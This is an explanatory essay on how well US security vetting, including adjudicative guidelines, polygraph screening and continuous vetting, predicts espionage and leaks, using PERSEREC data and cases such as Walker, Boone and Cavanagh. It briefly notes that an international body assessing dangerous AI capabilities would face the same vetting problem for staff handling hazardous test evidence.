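# How well security vetting predicts espionage and unauthorized disclosure

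## What security vetting is and what it is asked to predict

Security vetting checks a person's record, finances, contacts and character before and during their access to secrets. Governments use it to decide which employees, soldiers and contractors may handle classified information. In the United States, those who pass receive a security clearance, an official decision that they may have access to secrets up to a stated level. The level depends on how much a release could harm national security. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organization RAND, lists the tests as "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

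Agencies want vetting to give them honest, sober employees and to protect against espionage and unauthorized disclosure. Espionage is secretly passing protected information to a foreign power, or trying to. Unauthorized disclosure is any release of protected information without permission, most visibly a leak to the press or public. Predicting who will commit either is harder than identifying bad employees, but discussions of vetting often treat the two tasks as one.

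An international body that judged dangerous AI capabilities would face the same task. Its staff would need to see hazardous AI evidence, meaning material that shows what an AI system can do and would itself help someone cause harm or copy the system. One example is the full log of a test in which an AI system broke into a well-defended computer network. Inspectors need the log to judge the danger, but a thief could follow it step by step to attack a real network. Someone would have to decide who reads it, and the body could not simply adopt a national procedure, because a US clearance, for example, is open only to US citizens (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026, *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*) and depends partly on a judgment of loyalty to the United States.

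### One clearance from start to finish

An engineer whom a defense contractor wants for a job involving Top Secret documents cannot apply for a clearance on her own. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor her, normally after a conditional job offer. She then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, which covers topics such as past addresses, jobs, relatives abroad, debts, drug use and arrests. She may also have to give fingerprints, which the government checks against criminal records. The government is slowly introducing a simpler form. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform, reported in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that a little over 300 of the new forms were collected between April and June 2026.

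The sponsoring agency reads her answers and runs quick database checks on her credit, identity, citizenship and any police record. Some agencies grant an interim clearance at this point, so she may see certain secrets before the full inquiry ends.

That inquiry is the background investigation, which gathers the records, references and interviews used to make a clearance decision. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95 percent of these investigations. For intelligence jobs, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, investigators confirm where the applicant has worked, studied and lived. They talk to friends, neighbors, supervisors and co-workers, and go through the form with the applicant in person. The investigator reports the findings, including anything in the applicant's favor, but does not make the clearance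 decision.

Most clearances involve no polygraph, but some intelligence and law enforcement agencies require polygraph screening. This test records the bodily responses of applicants or staff to questions when no particular incident is under investigation. The questions may cover crime, illegal drugs, lies on security forms, espionage, sabotage and terrorism. US rules forbid an agency to act against someone solely on the examiner's technical reading of the test, but anything the person admits during the session can count against them.

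The next step is adjudication, in which a trained official in the sponsoring agency uses written guidelines to decide whether the investigation's findings should bar access. If the decision is favorable, the engineer must still show a need to know particular information at that level before getting access to it.

Vetting takes an average of 9 to 12 months from start to finish, according to the intelligence agencies. The Performance Accountability Council reported that the investigation alone averaged 82 days for new entrants to high-risk positions in the spring quarter of 2026, against a goal of 45. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that DCSA is trying to have AI make many very small decisions and then bring them to a human. The spring quarter's averages did not yet show a drop from months to hours.

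Once cleared, the engineer would traditionally have faced a reinvestigation, which repeated the background investigation every five years or more. DCSA ended reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. It now relies on continuous vetting, which uses automated checks of records such as arrests, credit and travel while a person holds a clearance. *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), a DCSA guidance note for contractors, still requires the engineer to file a new questionnaire every five years, whatever her clearance level. She must also report certain changes in her life and worrying behavior by colleagues.

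### The adjudicative guidelines

The written standard for adjudication is the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance policy. The guidelines apply across the executive branch and cover thirteen subjects, each with a list of facts that raise concern and a list of facts that can lessen it.

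| Guideline | Subject | Example of a fact that raises concern |
|---|---|---|
| A | Allegiance to the United States | Support for sabotage, espionage or terrorism against the country |
| B | Foreign influence | A relative abroad through whom a foreign power could apply pressure |
| C | Foreign preference | Failure to report a foreign passport |
| D | Sexual behavior | Conduct that leaves the person open to coercion |
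| E | Personal conduct | A deliberate omission on a security form |
| F | Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, or wealth that known income cannot explain |
| G | Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving, or drinking on the job |
| H | Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drug use while holding a clearance |
| I | Psychological conditions | Failure to follow a prescribed treatment plan |
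| J | Criminal conduct | A pattern of minor offenses |
| K | Handling protected information | Attempts to view files outside one's need to know |
| L | Outside activities | Paid or unpaid work for a foreign government |
| M | Use of information technology | Unauthorized entry into a computer system |

A worrying fact seldom settles a case by itself. The guidelines also list conditions that can "mitigate" it, meaning they reduce the concern enough to allow access. Debt is a concern under Guideline F because a person in financial trouble may lack self-control or turn to illegal ways of raising money. If the engineer owes $40,000 because of an unexpected medical emergency, acted responsibly, and has kept to a repayment plan, an adjudicator has good grounds for clearing her. If she lost the same sum at a casino and hid the loss, the concealment counts against her under Guideline F, and pathological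 gambling is a separate concern under Guideline I.

The adjudicator then weighs all the favorable and unfavorable information together, which the guidelines call the whole-person concept. Relevant factors include the applicant's age at the time, the seriousness of the conduct, and the chance that it will recur. An agency can clear her with a warning about future incidents, or on condition that she accepts extra monitoring or files regular financial statements. The adjudicator resolves any doubt in favor of national security. Few things bar an applicant automatically. Current illegal drug use does, and so does a conviction that led to a year or more in prison if she needs access to the most sensitive categories of information, though an agency can waive the bar for a conviction.

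The scheme relies heavily on the applicant's candor. Under the guidelines, adjudication is "predicated upon individuals providing relevant information" about themselves, and a deliberate lie is itself a serious concern. That rule helps only when investigators detect the lie. The guidelines contain "no positive test for allegiance," only negative indicators, such as support for acts against the United States. An applicant who shows none of them passes on that point, even if she is disloyal and hides it.

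### Reliability, disloyalty and future betrayal

An adjudicator could be answering any of three questions: whether a person is generally reliable, meaning sober, solvent, truthful and careful with rules; whether the person is disloyal now, perhaps already working for a foreign service; or whether the person will betray the trust placed in them at some point in a career that may last thirty years. Most of the thirteen subjects bear directly on general reliability.

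Researchers have long drawn this distinction. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) wrote in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* that clearance procedures are "not designed to identify spies", and they counted at least six people who gained or kept a clearance while spying. They worked for PERSEREC, the US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which has kept a database of American espionage cases since the 1980s.

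The case of David Boone shows that vetting can detect unreliability without detecting present disloyalty. Boone, an Army cryptanalyst, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1988 and volunteered to spy. When he came up for reinvestigation two years later, the investigators noticed his debts and revoked his access. He resigned from the Army in 1991, and nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998, when the FBI caught him in a sting.

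Future betrayal is even harder to predict, because at the time of vetting there may be nothing to find. Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that, with few exceptions, people do not seek a clearance in order to spy; they decide later, as opportunity, need and circumstances change. Thomas Cavanagh was an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop with access to documents on stealth technology. In 1984 his marriage had failed and his debts were mounting. He feared that his upcoming five-year reinvestigation would expose the debts and that he would lose his clearance and his job. He offered classified documents to the Soviets, but the FBI intercepted him. His previous investigation could hardly have found these debts, because his marriage had not yet broken down. The prospect of the next investigation seems to have been part of his motive for spying.

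Psychological testing would not obviously improve vetting's predictions. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, another PERSEREC study, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) examined whether the Defense Department should test more or all of its applicants to prevent deliberate harm by insiders, a broader category than espionage. They reviewed the unclassified literature and interviewed nine specialists. They started from the Critical Pathway, a well-known model in which personal predispositions combine over time with stress, worrying behavior and weaknesses in the organization. According to the study's preface, the model is descriptive rather than predictive. Baweja and colleagues found solid evidence that some traits, including narcissism and a tendency to disgruntlement, are associated with a higher risk. But much of the evidence comes from looking back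 at known offenders, only a small minority of people with such traits ever do harm, and applicants who want the job have a strong incentive to slant their answers. They judged large-scale testing premature and advised against relying only on a test at entry, since a person's risk changes.

A vetting process can therefore predict reliability well and betrayal badly. If an agency turns away every heavy drinker, chronic debtor and habitual liar who applies, it will probably lose fewer documents. But it may still hire a sober, solvent analyst who, eight years later and after a bitter divorce, writes to a foreign embassy offering secrets.

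### Why success is hard to measure

A shop example can introduce three terms that help describe the difficulty. In this example, 5 of a shop's 1,000 customers in a day steal something, and a guard stops everyone with a large bag. Four of the 5 thieves carry one, as do 100 of the 995 honest customers. The base rate is the share of people tested who are thieves, here 5 in 1,000, or 0.5 percent. The hit rate is the share of thieves who are flagged, here 4 in 5, or 80 percent. A false positive is an innocent person who is flagged, and here there are 100.

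Although the guard catches 80 percent of thieves, only 4 of the 104 people stopped are thieves. If half the customers were thieves, the same rule would stop about 400 thieves and 50 honest people, and the guard would be right almost nine times in ten, solely because the base rate is higher. The base rate of betrayal among vetted people is far lower than that of theft in a shop. For 1985, the peak year, Herbig and Wiskoff counted 35 Americans known to be spying or trying to. The Defense Department alone had 4.3 million cleared people that year, so there was fewer than one known spy for every 100,000 clearances.

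A security agency cannot count all its vetting errors. People it refuses never get the chance to betray it, so nobody learns whether a refusal stopped a spy or turned away a loyal applicant, and the number of false positives stays unknown. Among the people it clears, a spy whom nobody catches counts as a success, so the share of spies that vetting catches is also unknown.

Known cases are a poor substitute for a full count of spies. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that some identified spies' cases remain classified, the government has declined to prosecute others for fear of revealing secrets in open court, and an unknown number of spies have never been discovered. The trend in public cases can also mislead, since they tripled in the 1980s partly because the government had become more willing to prosecute. Herbig and Wiskoff also could not establish whether problems such as debt and drinking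 were more common among spies than among other cleared people, and without that comparison nobody can say how well such problems predict espionage. No government is likely to run a clean experiment, which would require giving a random sample of applicants access to real secrets regardless of what their investigations had found, and then waiting decades.

The Performance Accountability Council tracks what it can measure, such as days per case and rejected forms. Its main indicator of how well agencies manage risk is the share of the workforce enrolled in continuous vetting, which stood at 78 percent in mid-2026. Managers can use these figures to check whether the vetting process is running, but not to determine how many spies and leakers it stops.

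Even when all the facts of a case are known, it can be hard to judge whether vetting succeeded. Boone was a spy, and his reinvestigation ended his access to secrets, which is a large part of what vetting is for. But no one suspected him of spying for another eight years. Whether the reinvestigation counts as a success depends on which of the three questions the investigators were supposed to answer.

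## Four views of how much vetting can do

Nobody can count the spies whom vetting stops, so well-informed people still disagree about its value. Some hold that vetting filters out or deters most potential betrayers. Others hold that trustworthiness declines over time, so later checks matter more than the one at entry. Agencies that use the polygraph argue that it reveals facts no record contains. Because betrayal is rare, a few researchers and officials would focus more on what each post gives access to. Commissions and researchers often held two or three of these views at once and disagreed mainly about where to spend additional money.

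### Vetting filters and deters

The Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the Joint Security Commission to review security after the Cold War. Its *Personnel Security* (1994) makes an unusually strong case for screening people, which the commission called "the first and best defense". It reasoned that the government depends completely on cleared people to protect its secrets, and that one of them can do great damage. A safe doesn't stop someone who is trusted with the combination. Without adequate screening, the commission wrote, other security measures would be "a worthless facade and a waste of resources".

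Agencies can support this view by citing the applicants they refuse, those who withdraw, and the small number of cleared people who later betray them.

The refusal figures are patchy. In the fiscal year ending September 2021, the Defense Department's adjudicators closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 denials of new applicants and revocations of existing clearances, or about 0.2 percent. Jones, who collected the published figures for a job board in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* (2026), warns that this total also includes decisions about general fitness for government jobs and about identity credentials, so the true rate for clearance applicants could be higher. ClearanceJobs (2021), a news site for cleared workers, obtained earlier figures under the Freedom of Information Act that averaged about 5,657 denials and revocations a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019. Nothing published explains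 the gap, and the two counts may not cover the same decisions.

Some intelligence agencies report much higher rates. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence last named those agencies in its *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*.

| Agency, fiscal 2015 | Denials (percent) | Revocations (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 7.0 | 0.6 |
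| National Security Agency (NSA) | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Department of State | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The CIA's denial rate was 85 times the FBI's, but agencies record rejections differently, so the CIA was not necessarily that much stricter. ODNI explained that the FBI and the State Department may drop an applicant at an earlier review of general suitability, and their human resources offices then cancel the case before a clearance denial can be recorded. Other agencies weigh everything in the clearance decision itself. The rates also vary considerably from year to year. In the previous year's report, which FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) summarized, the NSA's denial rate was 9.2 percent and the CIA's was 6.5 percent.

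More recent figures are harder to find. ODNI blacked out the denial rates in its report for fiscal 2019, and according to Jones it has released no edition since. DCSA (2025) lists about 722,800 adjudications among its headline figures for fiscal 2025, but no refusals. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, also reported in December 2025 that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it had reviewed from seven agencies were unreliable. In one quarter, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 Top Secret decisions on contractors, but its case records supported only 142. In Britain, a member of Parliament asked how many people without the necessary clearance had received an exemption in 2025, and the government answered that it does not comment on security matters (UK Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026).

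The reasons for refusal are more informative than the rates. Jones found one breakdown of real denials, covering 486 defense contractor staff in 2017. Adjudicators cited money problems in 378 of those cases, personal conduct in 102, drug use in 66 and criminal conduct in 63. Allegiance to the United States does not appear on the list. Money problems also outnumbered all other issues combined in 2021, according to ClearanceJobs' *top reasons for security clearance denial in 2021* (2022). An appeals board reviewed 462 Defense Department denials that year and granted eligibility in 127, more than a quarter, so government reviewers often disagreed with a refusal. On this evidence, agencies mostly refuse people they judge unreliable and seldom refuse anyone for disloyalty.

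Refusal rates alone don't show how well vetting screens out spies. A rate can be low because agencies also prescreen, using a short form or interview to drop people who have little chance of a clearance before they formally apply. The Joint Security Commission credited prescreening with the very low denial rates among military recruits and people considered for access to the most sensitive intelligence. A higher refusal rate, meanwhile, may stop few spies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people apply, agencies refuse 10,000, and 10 of the 990,000 they clear later spy. If the refused applicants were ten times as likely to spy as those who passed, the refusals prevented about one further case. The refused group would have to be about a hundred times as likely to spy for refusals to have stopped as many spies as got through, and nobody has measured the real ratio.

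Withdrawals are even weaker evidence. In the Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security* (1997), part of an official review of government secrecy, officials at one agency estimated that about 10 percent of applicants withdrew, but often blamed delays that applicants could no longer afford to wait out. The rarity of known spies is as consistent with a workforce in which hardly anyone would ever have spied as it is with very effective vetting.

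Deterrence could matter more than any of this, because it would work on people who never enter the records. Someone with a secret to hide may not apply, and an employee who expects another check may follow the rules. Most of the evidence concerns the polygraph. According to the Joint Security Commission, the CIA's Inspector General credited the test with reducing fraud and other wrongdoing at the agency. A 1993 study by the intelligence director's Counterintelligence Center and a separate research project both concluded that the polygraph significantly deterred espionage. In an internal paper, *The Value of the Polygraph in CIA's Personnel Security Program*, the CIA (1993) more cautiously described deterrence as "difficult to quantify". The CIA has kept much of that passage secret, so outsiders cannot judge the basis for that description.

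Fear of a check can also push someone toward espionage, as it seems to have done with Thomas Cavanagh, the Northrop engineer who dreaded his reinvestigation. Vetting probably discourages some applicants with a criminal record or a drug habit. But the published evidence that it discourages future spies consists almost entirely of conclusions by the agencies that run the checks, without the data others would need to test them.

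### Trust decays

In their PERSEREC report, Herbig and Wiskoff accept that screening at entry is necessary, particularly for young military personnel, but think the government relies on it too heavily. "People change, and actions that would have been unthinkable at one time" can later become attractive, they write. The greatest risk of losing critical information, they add, comes from people who have held positions of trust for some years, yet the system spends most on newcomers. Since most spies decide to spy after they are cleared, Herbig and Wiskoff want to move money into repeated reviews and continuous monitoring.

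Two official commissions had already reached much the same conclusion. The Joint Security Commission wrote that very few applicants intend to commit espionage when they seek the job. The Moynihan Commission agreed and traced the emphasis on screening applicants to the early Cold War, when the government built its system out of fear that the Soviet Union and its allies would plant agents in its offices. The commission named two spies, Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-tai Chin, who were already working for foreign services when the government hired them. It attributed their hiring partly to poor initial screening but regarded them as rare exceptions.

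Later review was nonetheless among the first things agencies cut. In 1995 the Defense Investigative Service, which then ran most military background investigations, announced that it could no longer afford routine reinvestigations. It softened the policy after senior NSA officials objected.

Supporters of this view have proposed making the timing of reinvestigations unpredictable, so that employees cannot prepare for them. They have also proposed checking finances and travel for a period after someone leaves a sensitive job, because some people began or continued spying after they had left. Both commissions also wanted better counseling for employees in trouble. They thought that some spies had seen espionage as a way out of a personal crisis, and that timely help might have stopped them from spying. The Moynihan Commission conceded that nobody can count how many betrayals counseling prevents.

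Counseling and monitoring can interfere with each other, because employees who believe that every problem will reach the security office have a good reason to hide their problems. James Hall, an Army warrant officer who sold documents to the Soviet and East German services, reportedly sought help for his alcoholism from a military program but did not go back after a counselor warned him that attending could damage his career.

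This view's main premise has a weakness, because entry screening may be part of the reason few known spies joined in order to spy. A foreign intelligence service that expects a thorough investigation may wait to recruit someone already inside rather than have an agent apply. If agencies relaxed the entry check, infiltration might become more common. The files don't show whether it would, because they cover only people who applied while the checks were in place.

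Reviewing people later may also fail to find those who have changed. Hall passed two reinvestigations while he was spying. The Moynihan Commission itself saw "little likelihood of catching spies" through the standard investigations of the time, at entry or afterwards. So the argument for moving resources depends on a better kind of later check. The United States has now replaced most reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which is broadly what these authors asked for.

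### The polygraph reaches what records cannot

A background investigator can find an unpaid debt or an arrest because a bank or a court recorded it, but no institution keeps a record of a secret meeting with a foreign officer. The CIA and the NSA, which give polygraph tests to all applicants for staff jobs, argue that polygraphs fill this gap. The CIA says the most useful facts the tests produce are often "known only to an individual" or a few close associates.

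In a polygraph session, the facts come mostly from what people say and much less from the chart. The examiner first goes over every question with the applicant. If the applicant mentions that she once stole from an employer, he rewords the question to begin with "except for what you have disclosed to me" and asks whether there was anything else. After the test, he asks her to explain any strong reaction. If she admits something more, he rewords the question again and runs another round. This continues until the reactions stop, she ends the interview, or he decides that she needs another session.

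The agencies report large yields from this process. An interagency group found in 1991 that the polygraph had brought out derogatory information, meaning facts that count against a person, in 70 percent of the cases in which agencies used it. The CIA's medical office told the Joint Security Commission that its broad version of the test screened out half to three-quarters of the most troubled applicants. In a 1993 letter to the White House, which the Moynihan Commission quoted, the NSA said that more than 95 percent of its information on people who fell short of the clearance guidelines came from voluntary admissions in the polygraph process.

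The order of the steps inflates that last figure. Agencies give the polygraph before the background investigation to save the cost of investigating people who disqualify themselves, so investigators never get a chance to find the same facts. An ordinary interview can also draw out a lot. In a 1996 PERSEREC study cited by the Moynihan Commission, the subject supplied incriminating information on the form or in the interview in 81 percent of the cases where investigators found any. An equally long and searching interview without the polygraph might have produced some of the information that agencies credit to it.

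The CIA had better evidence than the raw yields. It reviewed employees of other departments whom it had turned down for temporary posts because of what they admitted during the polygraph, and found that the problems had already existed at the time of their most recent background investigation. It also compared what applicants said during the polygraph with what they wrote on their forms, using a random sample of cases from 1991. Some admitted that they had deliberately withheld or falsified information, although the CIA has removed the percentage from the public version. The Defense Department, which tests people only after they have passed an investigation, also reported significant new admissions. The polygraph session therefore seems to bring out facts that the other steps miss.

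Those facts mainly concern reliability. The Joint Security Commission found that questions about crime and illegal drugs had always produced the most information. A 1984 study for the Director of Central Intelligence cited cases in which testing had "averted" major damage to national security, but the CIA has withheld the details.

The Joint Security Commission was not persuaded by the argument, made by some defenders of the polygraph, that its accuracy has little practical importance as long as people confess. People confess because they believe that the machine will expose a lie, and a practiced deceiver who does not believe this may pass. The CIA accepted that an inaccurate test could let in someone who meant to harm the agency. An internal working group proposed five studies of accuracy in August 1989, but four years later the CIA had done none of them because it lacked money and other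 resources.

### Betrayal is too rare to predict person by person

Herbig and Wiskoff did not think the problems adjudicators look for could predict espionage by themselves, because many cleared people have such problems and very few spy. The shop guard stopped 25 honest customers for each thief, and spies are far rarer than shoplifters. If a million cleared people included ten future spies, and a checklist flagged nine of them but only 1 percent of everyone else, an agency that acted on the checklist would remove more than a thousand loyal people for each spy.

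An agency that cannot identify the ten spies among the million can still limit how much any one person can take. Herbig and Wiskoff complained of a "persistent preference for assessment of the person rather than the position" and wanted agencies to assess jobs as well as people. They did not claim that agencies should rely mainly on limiting what each job gives access to. That stronger conclusion holds only if no test becomes accurate enough to identify spies despite their rarity.

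The main study of vulnerable positions is *Assessment of Position Factors that Increase Vulnerability to Espionage* (1993) by Kent Crawford and Michael Bosshardt. Herbig and Wiskoff described it as a rare example of such work. Crawford and Bosshardt looked at jobs with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely held intelligence that requires special approval. They drew up a list of features that might make a job vulnerable and asked intelligence specialists to validate them. Professionals then ranked the features that had held up best. These four came out on top:

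- the sensitivity of the classified information
- the degree of contact with foreign nationals
- how often the person has access to classified information
- the threat from foreign intelligence at that location

Crawford and Bosshardt also ranked the features by how easily a security manager could change them. A hypothetical translator at an embassy in a hostile capital reads sensitive cables every day and meets local officials every week, so her post is vulnerable on all four counts. An archivist in the home country opens an equally sensitive file twice a year and meets no foreigners. The embassy cannot move to a safer city, but it might send the translator only the cables she has to translate.

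The ranking summarizes expert opinion. Herbig and Wiskoff called the results suggestive and asked for further research. They mentioned no comparison with the posts in which spies had worked. The specialists may have been thinking of the same few famous cases.

At least one organization has changed a post in this way. Marine Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, a guard at the US embassy in Moscow, gave classified information to the Soviets. After the scandal broke in 1986, the Marine Corps began staffing Eastern Bloc embassies only with guards who had already served at another embassy, a rule it could apply without predicting which guards would give away secrets.

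The Moynihan Commission proposed a broader scheme, an index that would rank employees by the harm they could do. The ranking would consider the sensitivity of the post, the threat to it and the person's clearance level, and those ranked highest would be reviewed more often and in more detail. The index would target vetting by position but would not necessarily reduce anyone's access. Clearance level alone would be a poor guide, since more than a fifth of the spies in PERSEREC's database held no clearance above Secret.

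Agencies could also clear fewer people. The Joint Security Commission found that agencies routinely requested clearances for guards, shipyard workers and cafeteria staff who only needed to enter a building. In October 2015, by ODNI's count, about 4.25 million people were eligible for access to classified information, but roughly 1.38 million of them did not have access.

In practice, limits on access tend to weaken. The Moynihan Commission found that agencies seldom applied the need-to-know rule strictly outside certain special programs. Confidence in vetting can loosen the limits further. The CIA listed a freer flow of classified information within the agency and "minimal information security checks" among the benefits of the polygraph. These looser controls make sense if the test keeps spies out, but they allow a spy who passes it to steal more.

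Tight limits on access also have a drawback, because analysts cannot use reports they are not allowed to see. The Joint Security Commission wanted to release more information from restricted compartments to more cleared people, and argued that this required stronger personnel security. An agency that restricted access instead could rely less on its judgment of each employee, but its staff would find it harder to share what they knew.

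### The factual questions between them

Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether future spies looked different from their colleagues when adjudicators cleared them. If they already had more debts or had told more lies, stricter decisions at entry would have stopped some of them. If the trouble began years later, the case for repeated review is stronger. If the spies never stood out, limits on access are the safer investment. PERSEREC's case files can help show when the trouble began, but they contain no matched group of loyal employees to compare the spies with.

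How much vetting can do also depends on whether the known failures came from the method or from careless use of it. Army Sergeant Clyde Conrad had been spying for about three years when the Army reaffirmed his Top Secret clearance in 1978. Investigators did not question his apparent unexplained wealth or notice that he often worked late, alone, in the classified vault. A more careful investigator might have asked about both. If most failures resemble Conrad's, agencies could improve vetting a great deal by following their existing rules, though even a diligent investigator would miss a spy with no visible problems.

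How much the polygraph or any other individual test can do depends on its accuracy. Suppose one cleared person in 100,000 is a spy and a test catches every spy. For at least half of the people it flags to be spies, it must wrongly flag no more than about one loyal person in 100,000. In 2003, the National Research Council reviewed the scientific evidence on the polygraph and judged the test too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

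It is still unclear whether monitoring people after clearance works. Automated checks can find a new debt or an arrest sooner than a review every five years. To justify moving resources away from entry screening, they would also have to lead investigators to people who are about to betray secrets, or have just begun to, without losing those cases among thousands of ordinary money troubles.

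## What the files on known spies show

PERSEREC has spent decades collecting files on Americans caught spying or trying to spy. Most of these people had problems that an adjudicator would have wanted to know about, but this does not establish whether they had more such problems than their colleagues.

### How the Walker case led to a database

John Walker handled secret codes as a Navy radioman and sold them to the Soviet Union for at least 17 years. He had been convicted of burglary in his youth and joined the Navy instead of going to jail, a choice young offenders often had at the time. He was one of eleven Americans arrested for espionage in 1985. A commission under General Richard Stilwell then reviewed the Defense Department's security practices and complained that it had hardly any research on espionage or personnel security to work from. The department founded PERSEREC in 1986 to provide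 that research.

PERSEREC has published its findings in four public reports. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) covered 117 people. The number rose to 150 in Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), 173 in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), and 209 in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017).

The researchers worked mostly from press accounts, biographies and other public sources. Coders followed a detailed codebook to record each person's age, clearance level, debts, motive and other characteristics, and the reports compare how often each entry occurs. Herbig considered 209 people too few for more sophisticated statistics.

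The database includes people who were never convicted of espionage, such as those who defected or killed themselves before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, as long as there was clear evidence that they spied or tried to. The authorities stopped 54 of the 209 people before they had passed anything on.

PERSEREC has also changed its definition of a case. In 2002 it moved wartime spies into a separate file. In 2008 it added people charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power. By 2017 the database also held some leakers, illegal exporters of military technology and thieves of trade secrets. "Classic" espionage, in which someone passes national security secrets to a foreign government, made up 95 percent of the cases that began in the 1980s but only 78 percent of those that began from 1990 on. Some of the apparent change in American spies therefore reflects changes in what prosecutors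 charged and what PERSEREC counted.

### Who spied, and who had a clearance

The 2017 report sorts the 209 people by when they began to spy rather than when they were caught. The motives in this table are each person's only or main motive.

| Percent of each group | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held a clearance when spying began | 75 | 68 | 55 |
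| Held no clearance | 18 | 28 | 43 |
| Served in uniform | 50 | 47 | 24 |
| Aged 20 to 29 | 34 | 46 | 16 |
| Aged 40 or older | 24 | 24 | 51 |
| Spied for money | 44 | 63 | 37 |
| Spied from divided loyalties | 22 | 18 | 35 |
| Spied from disgruntlement | 17 | 7 | 15 |

In all, 138 of the 209 held a clearance when they began, 62 held none, and the status of the other nine is unknown. So about two-thirds of known spies had already passed a vetting process. (The 2008 report puts the share at 80 percent in one passage, but its own count, 119 of 173, comes to 69 percent.)

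The growing share of spies without a clearance is only partial evidence that vetting matters less than it used to. Of the 62, 22 relied on an accomplice who had access or remembered secrets from an earlier job. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, never had access to classified material, but for three decades she helped her husband, a State Department analyst, pass secrets to Cuba. Another 12 had once had access themselves and drew on their memories or on papers they had kept. Five stole classified material and two only pretended to have access to it. The remaining 21, including five who dealt in technology under export controls, passed unclassified information, and a clearance check would not normally have applied to them. Adding the 138, the 22 and the 12 gives 172 people, or about four in five, who depended on access that some agency had approved for them or for a partner.

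American spies have also become older. More than half of those who began spying in 1990 or later were at least 40. One of the oldest was Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer who worked as a contractor at a military headquarters in Hawaii and held a clearance for the most sensitive intelligence. In 2011, at 59, he began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese student and was soon sending her classified information. His clearance required him to report foreign contacts, so he listed her under a masculine version of her name.

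The spies' ages are weak evidence for the view that trust decays. A 45-year-old spy may have held a clearance for twenty years or for six months, and the published tables do not separate the two. The cleared workforce also changed. Herbig links the doubling of contractors' share among spies to the government's hiring of contractors after the September 11, 2001 attacks. If people with access became older on average, the spies among them would have too, even if age had no effect on loyalty.

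The figures on motive require even more caution, because coders had to infer a person's reasons from published accounts, often including the spy's own explanation after arrest. Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective. Divided loyalties have probably become more common as a motive relative to money, though the wider definition of espionage contributed to this shift. Herbig defines divided loyalties as a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts ahead of the United States. The shift makes vetting harder, because a private commitment to another country may leave no record.

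Blackmail, which several of the adjudicative guidelines aim to prevent, has almost disappeared from the files. Coercion was the only or main motive for five people who began spying before 1980 and for nobody who began later. Agencies may have stopped clearing people who could be blackmailed, or foreign services may have found volunteers easier to work with. About 60 percent of the spies who began after 1979 volunteered.

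### Warning signs in the files

In their 2002 report, Herbig and Wiskoff checked the 150 people then in the database against the adjudicative guidelines. They found that 80 percent had shown at least one behavior or condition of concern. These were the main ones:

| Concern | People (of 150) | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign attachments, such as relatives or business abroad | 66 | 44 |
| Debts that made them willing to sell information | 58 | 39 |
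| Illegal drug use | 40 | 27 |
| Heavy drinking | 40 | 27 |
| Allegiance to another country or cause | 30 | 20 |
| Spending beyond their known income | 27 | 18 |
| Gambling | 13 | 9 |
| Crimes against people or property | 11 | 7 |

An adjudicator vetting these people at entry would have seen much less than the table contains, because the coders included conduct from during the espionage as well as before it. Spending beyond one's income is often a result of selling secrets, so it could help expose a spy but not predict one. The most common item, a foreign attachment, is not misconduct.

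The true rates could be well above those in the table. If the public sources did not mention that someone drank, for example, the coders recorded "no or unknown", and newspapers print far more about famous spies than about obscure ones.

The signs also change from one generation of spies to the next, so a checklist based on the spies of the 1980s would have fit later ones poorly. Herbig found in 2008 that 41 percent of those who began spying in the 1980s had used illegal drugs or misused legal ones, compared with only one of the 37 people then on file who had begun since 1990. Heavy drinking fell from 30 percent in the earliest group to 8 percent in the latest, and gambling fell from 18 percent to none. Over the same period, the share with business or professional connections abroad rose from 15 to 51 percent.

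Herbig suggests that drug tests may explain part of the decline in drug use among known spies. If so, vetting changes the evidence used to judge it. Once agencies reliably turn away drug users, few spies will be drug users, and a researcher who looks only at spies could conclude that drug use never mattered.

Researchers have also looked for personal crises in the lives of spies. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 41 of the 150, or 27 percent, had gone through one in the months before they first tried to spy. By 2008, when 173 people were on file, the figure was 33 percent. The 2017 report describes a common sequence in which a problem such as a failing marriage builds up over months, and then a smaller event, perhaps one more lawyer's bill, pushes the person to act.

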